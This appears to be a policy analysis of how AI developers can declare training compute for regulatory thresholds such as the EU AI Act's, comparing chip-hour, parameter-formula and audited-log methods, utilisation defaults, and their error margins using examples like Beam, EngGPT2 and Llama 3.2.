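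Under this method, switching to a more efficient number format can increase the declared compute. Suppose a developer switches a training run from 16 to 8 bits and finishes it in 30 percent less time. The number of operations is the same, but the declaration rises by 40 percent because peak throughput doubles while chip-hours fall by less than half. A developer near a threshold would have a reason to avoid the 8-bit format, or to keep good enough records to use a higher tier.

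California's law counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The H100 has the same peak throughput for 8-bit integer and 8-bit floating-point operations, so using either figure gives the same result, but a declarant using another chip should check both.

### When the result is not an upper bound

The full-utilisation default is not an upper bound if chip-hours are missing, the peak throughput figure is too low, or some of the work ran on outside hardware.

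Developers can leave out chip-hours by accident or on purpose. DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours cover only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments, most of which the Commission would exclude. But DeepSeek also used one of its R1 models to help train V3, and any compute used to run R1 to write private training examples would count. If DeepSeek did this outside the reported hours, the 16-bit figure is too low by an unknown amount, and 21,000 missing chip-hours would be enough to change the result.

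Using too low a peak doesn't understate compute if that peak is still at least as high as the throughput the chips achieved, but several errors together can push it below that level. Suppose a developer trains in 8 bits on the SXM version of the H100 and reaches 60 percent utilisation, or about 1,187 trillion FLOP per second. If it mistakenly uses the 16-bit peak of the PCIe version, 756 trillion, its declaration is 36 percent too low.

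Work on outside hardware can cause much larger errors. If a company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B for 10,000 H100 hours, its own chips account for at most 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP at the 16-bit peak. The Commission's cumulative total also includes the training of the original model, which took about a thousand times as much compute. The declarant can use Tier 1 for the separate entry on outside work only if the other company discloses its chip-hours.

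The Tier 1 bound holds even if the listed chips do extra work, because it counts every listed hour at peak throughput. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses how a data centre could account for its chip operations or chip-hours to show that it had too little capacity left for a forbidden training run. Recomputation weakens an account based on operations, because an operator might hide other work among the extra operations, but that work would still fall within the Tier 1 bound.

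### An earlier proposal for approximations

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which argues for hard limits on AI compute, also proposes phased reporting. Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP would start by submitting well-documented, good-faith estimates every quarter. Later phases would raise the standard until each total came with cryptographic proof. Each phase would apply to every developer, whereas the tiers modelled on greenhouse gas reporting let developers with different records use different methods at the same time.

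In the essay's *Appendixes*, Aguirre calls for a "ground truth" count of operations and good approximations, but does not propose chip-hours times peak throughput as a fallback for training. For a single network trained on human-made data, he accepts the training total as developers customarily report it. His closest approximation to the chip-hours method is for inference (running a finished model), where he takes the rate of computation to be roughly the total speed of the cluster.

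A footnote in the essay contains something close to a Tier 1 calculation. Aguirre equates 10^25 FLOP with several months of computing on a cluster of about 1,000 H100s. At full 16-bit peak throughput, that cluster would take 117 days. He uses the comparison to convey the size of the threshold and does not suggest that developers declare their compute this way.

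## Choose the default utilisation factor

Full utilisation is the strictest default for Tier 1, but a rule-maker could choose a lower one. Two obvious candidates are 60 percent, which is high but realistic, and 40 percent, the middle of the range that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. If the chip-hours and the peak throughput are right, the size of the error depends only on the default and on the utilisation that the chips achieved:

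**overstatement factor = default utilisation ÷ actual utilisation**

A factor below 1 means that the declaration is too low.

| Actual utilisation | 100% default | 60% default | 40% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 1 | 0.67 |

### Utilisation in pre-training

Erben and colleagues take their range of 20 to 60 percent for language models from a 2022 article on Epoch AI's website. Most of the newer figures are in the lower half of that range, and some are below it.

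*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia (2026), reports that training on a group of the company's large internal clusters averaged about 20 percent utilisation over two weeks. Engineers consider 35 to 50 percent healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported their utilisation. The paper also covers 608 training jobs that ran on H100s in August and September 2025, which averaged 25 percent. The nine largest, on 5,888 chips each, averaged under 14 percent. One research group ran all 608 jobs, so they may not represent the industry.

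Some high figures are wrong. One of the jobs, on 288 chips, had a reported utilisation of 54 percent, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet, but counters on the chips showed 26 percent. The training software had overestimated the size of parts of the model. After the engineers corrected the operation count, the reported figure fell to 18 percent.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a much larger project, a language model whose parameters anyone can download. The company pre-trained Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, and utilisation reached 21 percent when the run was going smoothly. Median utilisation was 13.7 percent in mid-training, a later stage that uses selected data and longer texts, and it fell to 7.7 percent when the texts grew to 512,000 tokens.

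*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same pattern for a small Italian model trained on A100s. Utilisation averaged 21 percent in pre-training, 14 percent in long-text training, 8 percent in mid-training and well under 10 percent after that. EngGPT2 and Beam both use only some of their parameters for each token. This design probably lowers utilisation, because the chips have to send each token to the part of the model that will process it.

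The companies with the most capable models may achieve higher utilisation, but they rarely publish such figures. Higher utilisation is possible on a small cluster, since *Deep Ignorance* reports 56 percent on 128 chips.

### Which hours the percentage covers

A utilisation figure depends on which hours it covers. Beam's 21 percent drops to 18 percent once Reflection AI includes the slow periods after restarts. The run restarted 103 times in 21.9 days, and a typical restart took about an hour to bring the chips back near full speed. Training steps that the company kept took up 77 percent of the total time. The rest went on failures, repeated work and 1.7 days when the cluster was doing something else. Multiplying 18 percent by 77 percent gives about 14 percent of peak over the whole period.

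Erben and colleagues treat chip failures as a minor problem for compute estimates. They cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilisation in Llama 3's training by only about 1 percent. Beam lost far more, although a relaunch with better software raised its share of useful time to 92 percent for the last fifth of the steps. The default for reserved hours should therefore be lower than the one for active hours if the rule-maker wants both to be equally accurate.

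### Utilisation in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its developer trains it to favour the attempts that score well. Generating the attempts, called rollout, takes most of the time. *RollPacker* (2025) found that rollout took about 70 percent of the time in each training step on a cluster of 32 chips. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that the share was more than 95 percent when the model could write answers of 32,000 tokens or longer.

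Rollout uses a chip's arithmetic capacity poorly. The model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory for each one, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. Answers also vary greatly in length, and in many systems training cannot resume until the longest one is complete, so chips that finish early sit idle. In one step that *History Rhymes* examined, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76 percent of the rollout.

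*TIDE* (2026) estimates how much throughput such idleness wastes when the same chips alternate between rollout and training. These systems achieved 57 to 83 percent of the best throughput their workload allows. That maximum is itself well below the chip's peak, so these percentages can't serve as utilisation figures in the hardware formula.

Direct measurements of utilisation against peak throughput are scarce. In a March 2026 analysis of AI companies' compute spending, Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). These assumed ranges fit the figures for Beam and EngGPT2 better than the older ranges do.

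Reinforcement learning can also use more chip time than pre-training. Reflection AI ran it on about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, or 7.1 million chip-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pre-training. For each chip that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 others generated attempts. The company gives no utilisation figure for this stage. At 5 to 20 percent of the 16-bit peak, reinforcement learning would have taken between 2.9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 by the parameter formula, so the combined total could be above or below the EU's main threshold.

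### The defaults applied to two recent models

EngGPT2 is a useful test because its developers estimated their compute with the AI Act in mind. For most stages, they multiplied chip-hours by peak throughput and measured utilisation, then they added up the stages. The total was 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP from about 250,000 chip-hours, an overall utilisation of 20 percent. The table compares this total with the one each default would give. It does the same for Beam, using the 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second that Reflection AI uses.

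| Training | Estimated actual FLOP | 100% default | 60% default | 40% default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2, all stages | 5.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Beam, pre-training | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| Beam, reinforcement learning | Unknown | 5.7 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |

All three defaults would put EngGPT2 above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, although its training used little more than half that much. The practical effect would be small, because Ciarfaglia and colleagues already accept that their model is general-purpose.

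The result for Beam's pre-training matters more because even the 40 percent default triples the estimate and puts it just over the 10^25 threshold. If Reflection AI could leave out the 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work, the estimate would fall just below the threshold, to 9.7 × 10^24. The same default would have been only about 16 percent too high for Llama 3.1 405B, so a value that looked typical for a large model in 2024 can be badly wrong for one in 2026.

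### Who would stay at Tier 1

If developers can choose their tier, a moderate default also lets those with higher utilisation understate their compute. Suppose the default is 40 percent and a developer's chips run at 55 percent. At Tier 1, the developer declares 40 ÷ 55, or 73 percent, of its actual compute, so it could train a model with 1.37 × 10^25 FLOP and still declare less than 10^25. It needs only a rough estimate of its utilisation to know that the default gives the lower number.

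With a 40 percent default, a developer running at 25 percent utilisation would declare 1.6 times its actual compute, so it has a reason to measure. As inefficient developers move to higher tiers, those left at Tier 1 are increasingly the ones for whom the default is too low. If three developers have equal chip-hours and utilisation of 25, 40 and 55 percent, a 40 percent default gives the correct total for the group. If the least efficient one leaves, the other two average 47.5 percent and their combined declarations are 16 percent too low. Better statistics on average utilisation would not solve this, because the developers still using the default would have above-average utilisation.

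With a 60 percent default, only developers whose utilisation is above 60 percent could under-declare their compute by using the default, and none of the runs described here exceeded that level. With a 100 percent default, no developer could. One of the main arguments for a high default is that it gives any developer near a threshold a reason to keep better records.

### The EU's 30 percent margin

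The European Commission's 30 percent margin is a share of the reported figure, so the actual compute must be between 0.7 and 1.3 times the declared compute. At Tier 1 the chip-hours and peak are the same on both sides of the comparison, so actual utilisation must be between 0.7 and 1.3 times the default:

| Default | Actual utilisation that meets the margin |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% or more |
| 60% | 42% to 78% |
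| 40% | 28% to 52% |

A single default can meet the margin for every developer only if the highest utilisation is no more than 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.86, times the lowest. In the range that Erben and colleagues give, the highest is three times the lowest, so no single default can do this. A 40 percent default would just cover Epoch AI's older range of 30 to 50 percent. But none of the three defaults covers EngGPT2's overall utilisation of 20 percent or Beam's pre-training utilisation.

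Two defaults could cover utilisation from 20 to 60 percent, but a developer would have to know its approximate utilisation to choose between them, and Tier 1 is meant for developers who don't know theirs. A default of 28 percent would work for developers between about 20 and 36 percent, and one of 47 percent for those between about 33 and 61 percent.

A more practical change would be to limit only understatement at Tier 1. The 30 percent margin limits overstatement and understatement equally, which makes sense for a best estimate but not for a deliberately high one. Under a one-sided margin, the 100 percent default would always pass, the 60 percent default would pass at actual utilisation of up to 78 percent, and the 40 percent default at up to 52 percent. The Commission would have to amend its guidelines.

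### Room for other mistakes

A high default also compensates for errors elsewhere in the declaration. If a developer's chips ran at 40 percent utilisation, it could omit up to 60 percent of its chip-hours under a 100 percent default without declaring less compute than it used. Under a 60 percent default, it could omit up to a third. Under a 40 percent default, any missing chip-hours would make the declaration too low.

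This makes 100 percent the best choice where records are poor or outside computing is hard to trace. Where the regulator can trust the chip-hours, 60 percent seems better. It reduces every overstatement by two fifths and gives up little protection, since an H100 can reach only about 80 percent of peak in practice, according to the engineering handbook cited earlier. A developer at that ceiling would declare 25 percent too little, and one at 56 percent would still declare slightly too much. There is some precedent in climate policy for a default near the top of the observed range, since the IPCC notes that rules for conservative estimates sometimes draw on its uncertainty ranges. A 40 percent default is hard to justify because it would overstate most of the recent runs while still understating compute for the developers who would gain most from using it.

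A rule must also specify the peak throughput to which its default percentage applies, whatever that percentage is. Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 chips that sometimes mixed 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers and sometimes used only 16-bit numbers. Each chip's throughput stayed roughly constant. But the chips' 4-bit peak is four times their 16-bit peak, so the same work might count as 40 percent utilisation against the 16-bit peak and 10 percent against the 4-bit peak. If the rule uses the peak of the smallest format, as Erben and colleagues advise for chips running several formats at once, a 40 percent default would overstate the compute fourfold.

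A rule-maker could also set a lower default for reinforcement learning, perhaps 20 percent, the top of Epoch AI's assumed range. With 60 percent for pre-training and 20 percent for reinforcement learning, Beam's declaration for the two stages would be 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 5.0 × 10^25. But developers would then have an incentive to label other training as reinforcement learning. There are also too few published measurements to show that 20 percent is high enough, so the rule-maker should probably wait for more before setting a separate default.

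### When a high figure is not the cautious one

The argument for a high default depends on the declared figure being compared with a fixed threshold. Under the EU's one-third rule for modified models, a higher figure for the original model raises the threshold above which a modifier becomes a provider. The Commission made this threshold relative because changing a large model takes more compute than changing a small one in the same way. If the original model poses systemic risk, a modifier above the threshold also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models.

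Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation and declares 3 × 10^25 FLOP under the full-utilisation default. A company that modifies the model should become a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is 4 × 10^24 FLOP based on the actual compute, but 10^25 FLOP based on the declared compute. A company that uses a carefully measured 6 × 10^24 FLOP should therefore become a provider, but is exempt because the declared figure is too high.

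The error can go the other way if the modifier also uses Tier 1. The default then cancels out, and the modifier's apparent share is its true share multiplied by the ratio of the original developer's utilisation to the modifier's. Modifications often resemble the later stages of training, where utilisation tends to be low. If the original ran at 40 percent utilisation and the modification at 10 percent, a modifier that used a tenth as much compute as the original developer would appear to have used 40 percent as much, which is above the threshold.

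Section 3.2 of the Commission's guidelines already contains default values for modifiers who can't be expected to know the original's compute and can't estimate it:

- If the original model poses systemic risk, the mark is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

These defaults are conservative in the opposite direction from Tier 1, whether or not that was intended. A model that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk has used more than 10^25 FLOP, so a third of 10^25 is the lowest threshold that could apply to its modifiers. In the example, the company that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP would be covered if the original developer had disclosed nothing, but not if the developer had published its Tier 1 figure.

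The fallback can also be very strict. If the original model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and does not pose systemic risk, the correct threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but a modifier that can't find or estimate the original model's compute faces a threshold about 90 times lower. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications might meet the one-third criterion, but it expected the number to grow.

High declarations would cause a similar problem if regulators tied the threshold to the largest training runs. Erben and colleagues discuss a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known run. If the leading developer declared 2.5 times its actual compute, the threshold would also be 2.5 times too high, and models that should be covered would fall below it. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies might time or shape their disclosures to influence such a threshold, and they tentatively prefer continuous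 review by a dedicated body.

The Kyoto Protocol dealt with the same reversal in base-year emissions. A country's assigned amount, the total it could emit during the treaty period, depended on its emissions in the base year. If a country had to keep emissions at 92 percent of a base year of 100 million tonnes, overestimating the base year at 110 million would raise its annual allowance from 92 million tonnes to about 101 million. Conservative adjustments therefore had to avoid overestimating base-year emissions. They also had to avoid overestimating removals, such as the carbon that forests absorb, because countries could subtract removals from their emissions. The secretariat of the UN climate convention proposed extending the adjustment guidance to land use and forestry, including the base-year figures that helped to set the assigned amount (UNFCCC, 2005).

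Compute rules could likewise set the direction of caution separately for each use. A developer would declare a high figure for the 10^25 threshold and a best estimate for modifiers. If the developer had only Tier 1 records and could not make a best estimate, modifiers could use the Commission's fallback instead of a third of the inflated total.

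## Tier 2: estimate from the developer's own data

Most developers know more about their training runs than Tier 1 requires. If a developer knows its model's size and the number of training tokens, it can count operations without any hardware figures. If it measured chip utilisation during part of the run, it can use that value instead of the default. Either method gives a Tier 2 declaration without the full-run logging that Tier 3 requires.

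### Where the six comes from

The Commission cites *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) for the parameter formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens. Two of the six operations come from the forward pass, in which the chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total.

The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass because the software makes two calculations at each layer, each with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The first finds how the error in the model's prediction depends on the layer's parameters, so that the software can adjust them. The second finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the software uses to make the same calculations for the layer before.

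The token count must include repeats. The Commission's "Model G" trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. A developer that entered the size of the dataset instead would understate its training compute by a factor of 164.

Each training stage needs its own line in the estimate, and some stages need a different multiplier. Erben and colleagues give the example of a stage in which Tülu 405B was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Training took six operations per parameter per token, and a frozen copy of the model used two more to process the same answers. With 150 million tokens, the stage took 8 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^8, or about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP used in the original training. In reinforcement learning the extra term can be much larger, because generating each token takes about two operations per parameter,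 even in attempts the developer discards.

### Corrections to the formula

**Mixture-of-experts models** send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, so the formula should use only the active parameters. EngGPT2 has 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, reasonably close to the 5.7 × 10^22 that Ciarfaglia and colleagues calculated from chip-hours and utilisation. Using all 16 billion parameters would give 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the EU's lower threshold.

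**Frozen parameters.** A developer that adds a new ability to an existing model often keeps most of the parameters fixed. Erben and colleagues count four operations for each frozen parameter, because the backward pass still runs through it but doesn't calculate an adjustment:

**training compute ≈ (6 × trainable parameters + 4 × frozen parameters) × training tokens**

With 1 billion trainable parameters, 10 billion frozen ones and a trillion tokens, this gives 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 6.6 × 10^22 from the simple formula. The true figure is even lower if the frozen part comes before everything trainable, because the backward pass never reaches it and each frozen parameter requires only two operations per token.

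**Long texts.** Attention relates each token to the earlier ones, so its cost grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generating model, derives the extra cost per token as 6 × text length × width × layers, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. In a model of standard proportions, the ratio of this extra cost to the basic count is:

**text length ÷ (12 × width)**

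Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4 percent to the simple formula's estimate for texts of 8,192 tokens and 67 percent for texts of 131,072 tokens. About 5 percent of the training used the longer texts, so the weighted average is about 7 percent. This raises the estimate from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to 4.07 × 10^25, almost exactly the 4.06 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues report from a detailed calculation.

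The Commission seems to have miscopied the test for when this correction matters. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the extra compute for attention is relatively small if the model's *width* exceeds a twelfth of the text length in tokens. The Commission's footnote instead compares the *number of parameters* with that figure, a test that practically every language model passes. A hypothetical model with a billion parameters and a width of 2,000, trained on texts of 120,000 tokens, passes the Commission's test by a factor of 100,000. But attention adds five times the basic count, so the simple formula captures only a sixth of the total.

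A model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Looking up a token's numbers takes almost no compute, but turning the final result back into a prediction takes a full multiplication across the vocabulary. Researchers differ on whether to include these parameters in the formula. The choice hardly matters in a very large model, but in a one-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 2,000, they make up about a quarter of the total. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that ignoring these parameters can bias estimates for small models, so a declarant should include the output layer and state that it did.

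*Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, puts the multiplier for language models between 5 and 8 and calls 6 a conservative baseline. But 6 is not conservative for a threshold, because if the right multiplier is 8, a developer that applies 6 has used a third more compute than it declares, which is just outside the Commission's 30 percent margin.

Erben and colleagues suggest a correction for BitNet that looks wrong. BitNet is a model design that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations on one-bit numbers. They divide the usual multiplier of 6 by the design's energy saving, a factor of about 38, and conclude that the multiplier could be as low as 0.16. But an operation that uses less energy is still one operation, and they say elsewhere that all operations should count equally. With a multiplier of 0.16, a run that should count as 10^26 FLOP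 would appear as 2.7 × 10^24. Their other advice for such models, to count the operations performed, is much safer.

### Measuring utilisation on a sample

The second Tier 2 method keeps the chip-hours and peak throughput from Tier 1 but uses the utilisation the developer measured on part of the run. It suits developers whose training recipe is too complicated for the parameter formula.

Training software usually calculates utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, then dividing by peak throughput. This calculation uses the same operation count as the parameter formula, so a mistake in the count affects both methods, as in the Nvidia job with the overestimated model size. Counters on the chips provide a more independent measurement.

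No rule defines a representative sample, but the things that change utilisation suggest some conditions:

- The sample should come from the same model, on the same chips and with the same number format and cluster size.
- It should cover every stage and text length, and the developer should weight each by its chip-hours.
- It should include restarts and idle time if the declared chip-hours include them.
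- Somebody other than the developer should pick the dates, or the developer should pick them at random, because slow days produce a lower declaration.

The weighting can change the estimate substantially. If a developer spends a million chip-hours on pre-training at 40 percent utilisation and another million on reinforcement learning at 10 percent, the average is 25 percent. A sample from pre-training alone would overstate the total by a factor of 1.6. Utilisation also varies within a stage. EngGPT2's averaged 21 percent in pre-training but reached 31 percent in its best stretches, so an estimate based on those stretches would have been almost 50 percent too high.

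Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, give a real example of borrowed utilisation figures. Thomson Reuters made its Thomson models by training existing open models further. The developers measured utilisation at each stage on the smaller model and applied the results to the larger one:

| Stage of the larger model's training | Utilisation measured on the smaller model | Estimated FLOP |
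|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 85.0% ± 1.2 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Preference training | 66.4% ± 1.8 | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 35.0% ± 16.5 | 4.3 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 56.3% ± 19.3 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

The total is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If every stage were at the top or bottom of its range, the total would be 5.4 or 3.8 × 10^23, both within the Commission's margin. But these ranges describe only the smaller model, so they don't cover the error from applying its utilisation to a model about eleven times the size. The sample also fails the first condition above.

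The 85 percent is also suspiciously high, since the other training runs described above reached 56 percent at most. The developers may have recorded how much of the time the chips were busy, which monitoring tools often also call utilisation. A chip can be busy and still perform few operations. The parameter formula could settle the question. The larger model has 17 billion active parameters, so 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP implies about 2.5 trillion training tokens, or fewer if the texts were long. Chen and colleagues mention the formula as a cross-check but give no result.

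Their total also leaves out the original model's training, which belongs in the Commission's cumulative count.

### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough detail for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The twofold maximum difference mentioned earlier comes from work published in 2022. The 23-model comparison suggests that larger gaps occur, since one standard deviation above its average is 2.08.

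The study also reports an R² of 0.897, which means that a fitted line accounts for about 90 percent of the variation. But a declarant near a threshold needs an accurate figure for a particular model, and a high R² doesn't guarantee that. When models range from tiny to enormous, two rough methods will agree on which are large and which are small, even if they often disagree by a factor of two on a single model.

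When a developer can't tell which estimate is better, the higher one is the safer choice. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 and the developer declares the higher one, actual compute is 29 percent below the declaration if the lower estimate is right, which is just within the Commission's margin. Declaring the lower estimate when the higher one is right leaves actual compute 40 percent above the declaration, which exceeds the margin.

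### Averaging the two estimates

Erben and colleagues would have developers calculate both estimates and report an average, but their study names two different averages. The main text recommends the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. The annex, which contains the suggested guidance for developers, recommends the harmonic mean:

**harmonic mean = 2 × A × B ÷ (A + B)**

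The harmonic mean is always the lowest of the three common averages unless the two estimates are equal. In units of 10^24 FLOP, where the EU's main threshold is 10:

| Estimates | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| 8 and 13 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| 8 and 16 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 10.7 |

With estimates of 8 and 13, only the harmonic mean puts the model below the threshold. If 13 is correct, a developer using that mean declares 24 percent too little and avoids the presumption of systemic risk. The main text calls the geometric mean "more conservative", but it also leans towards the lower estimate, though less strongly, so neither mean guards against declaring too little compute near the threshold.

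A more basic problem with averaging is that a large gap usually means one estimate contains a mistake or covers different work, and an average keeps part of the error. A better approach, which the study suggests elsewhere, is to make a more detailed calculation when the two methods differ significantly. A Tier 2 rule could require developers to declare the higher estimate unless they can explain the gap. For example, recomputation would be a good explanation because chip counters include it and the Commission does not count it.

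### The case of Model H

The Commission's own guidelines contain an estimate that is probably about ten times too high. Its annex describes "Model H", an unnamed language model with a billion parameters that trained for 370,000 hours on H100s. The Commission assumed 50 percent utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The model is almost certainly Llama 3.2 1B. The model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists the same number of hours on the same version of the chip. It also gives the model's size as 1.23 billion parameters and its training data as up to 9 trillion tokens, so the Commission could have used the parameter formula:

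6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a tenth of the Commission's figure and falls below the 10^23 threshold that the annex was meant to justify. The threshold doesn't depend on this example, since six of the other seven models are at or above 10^23. But the gap is far outside the usual range. An honest developer could get two results that differ by close to the tenfold gap that Erben and colleagues would treat as a sign of misreporting.

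Distillation could explain part of it. During pre-training, the small model learned from the outputs of two larger teacher models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Running both teachers takes about 2 × 78 × 10^9 operations per token, 21 times as many as training the small model. The parameter formula leaves this work out, but chip-hours include it if the teachers ran on the same chips. For the Commission's figure to be right, the teachers would have had to process about 3.7 trillion tokens within the 370,000 chip-hours.

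That is unlikely, because Meta's model card lists a separate 86,000 hours for generating the teachers' outputs for this model and a larger sibling combined. Low utilisation is a simpler explanation. If the parameter formula is right, the chips ran at about 5 percent of peak, which is believable for such a small model, particularly if they also had to load the teachers' outputs. The hours may also cover work beyond a single pass through the data. Attention to long texts can't explain much of the gap, since closing it would require attention to add nine times the basic count.

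The model might still belong above 10^23 FLOP because Meta made it by pruning, or cutting down, a larger model. If the larger model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens, its training took around 7 × 10^23 FLOP. It is unclear whether updates made before pruning count towards the lower threshold.

Averaging the two estimates would not have helped. Their harmonic mean is 1.2 × 10^23 and their geometric mean is 2.1 × 10^23, but no plausible account of the training supports either number in particular. A short utilisation sample would have been much more useful, because it would have shown whether utilisation was anywhere near 50 percent.

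### What developers have to reveal

The parameter formula requires a developer to disclose its model's active parameter count and the number of training tokens, which many companies treat as trade secrets. The parameter count helps competitors work out what the model costs to run. Together, the two numbers also show how the company divided its budget between a bigger model and more data, a decision that took expensive experiments. The corrections require still more detail, such as the number of layers and the mix of text lengths.

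Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based estimates for regulation partly because they consider utilisation less sensitive. A developer that samples utilisation with chip counters can keep its model's size confidential. If it instead uses the figure from its training software, an auditor needs the model's size to check the operation count used to calculate that figure.

Developers could give the inputs to the regulator in confidence and publish only the total. Anyone who learns the model's active parameter count could still estimate the number of training tokens by dividing the total by six times that count. For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters and a declared 10^25 FLOP trained on about 17 trillion tokens. Rounding the total would hide some of this information, but the rounded figure has to be precise enough to compare with the threshold. *What Carries Forward?* (2026),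 a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, calls for hardware hours to only one significant figure. At that precision, 1.4 million chip-hours becomes 1 million. The true figure is 40 percent above the rounded one, which exceeds the Commission's 30 percent margin before the developer has estimated anything else.

In the EU, confidential disclosure adds only a modest burden, because the AI Office can already request documentation that includes a model's design specifications. Under a treaty, a state might have to declare its training compute to its rivals. It would then accept sampled utilisation more readily than the parameter formula, although inspectors would need some access to the chips to trust the sample.

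## Tier 3: report measured operations from audited logs

A Tier 2 declaration can rely on a sample of the training run, but Tier 3 requires records of the whole run and an independent auditor to check them. The logs that developers ordinarily keep don't include a running total of operations, so developers have to calculate it from other data in the logs. This makes the comparison with monitors in power station chimneys a little misleading.

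### What the logs record

| Record | What it contains | How to get operations from it |
|---|---|---|
| Training software log | Tokens processed and time per step | Multiply tokens by operations per token |
| Chip counters | Activity of the chip's matrix units, and its clock speed | Convert to utilisation, then multiply by peak throughput and time |
| Scheduler log | Which chips ran which job, and when | Multiply by peak throughput and a utilisation figure from elsewhere |
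| Profiler trace | Detailed activity over a few training steps, sometimes with operation counts | Add up the counts where they exist, but only for those steps |

The training software counts tokens, but it calculates operations using a formula for the model. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that a simulator can calculate utilisation in this way without any physical chips. A software log is therefore weak evidence of what the hardware did.

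Chip counters are better evidence, although the most useful one does not count operations either. Nvidia's *Profiling*, a guide to the company's monitoring tool, defines "tensor activity" as the fraction of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix units were active. Chips slow down when they get hot or reach a power limit, so Pedersen and colleagues also use the clock speed:

**utilisation ≈ tensor activity × clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed**

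Suppose an H100's matrix units are active in 45 percent of cycles while the chip runs at 1,500 MHz. The matrix units can run at up to 1,830 MHz, so utilisation is 0.45 × 1,500 ÷ 1,830, or about 37 percent. Multiplying this by the chip's 16-bit peak rate gives 1.3 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour. Other parts of the H100 can run at up to 1,980 MHz, and a developer that divided by that number would get a result about 8 percent too low.

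Profilers come closest to a true count. On Nvidia GPUs, they can count the operations in a particular calculation, but they slow the program down and only suit short tests. According to *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), traces from Google's TPU chips include a figure for the model's operations in each event, but the benchmark has to estimate operations from the model's design when it uses GPU traces.

A Tier 3 total is therefore still an inference in most cases. Its main advantage over Tier 2 is that the records cover the whole run.

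### How accurate the counters are

Pedersen and colleagues compared counters with software logs for the 608 Nvidia training jobs described earlier and found a correlation of only 0.53. It rose to 0.78 when they left out 82 jobs whose software had miscounted operations. The lower figure is more relevant to an auditor, who won't know in advance which formulas are wrong. In one group of jobs, the software treated every layer as the same standard type and reported 24.5 percent utilisation, while the counters showed 15.6 percent.

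Agreement was much better on large jobs. On jobs with 768 chips or more, the average gap was at most about 12 percent of the reported utilisation, well within the European Commission's 30 percent margin. On jobs with 16 chips, it was about 50 percent. This is encouraging because compute thresholds mostly concern large runs, although all the data come from one company.

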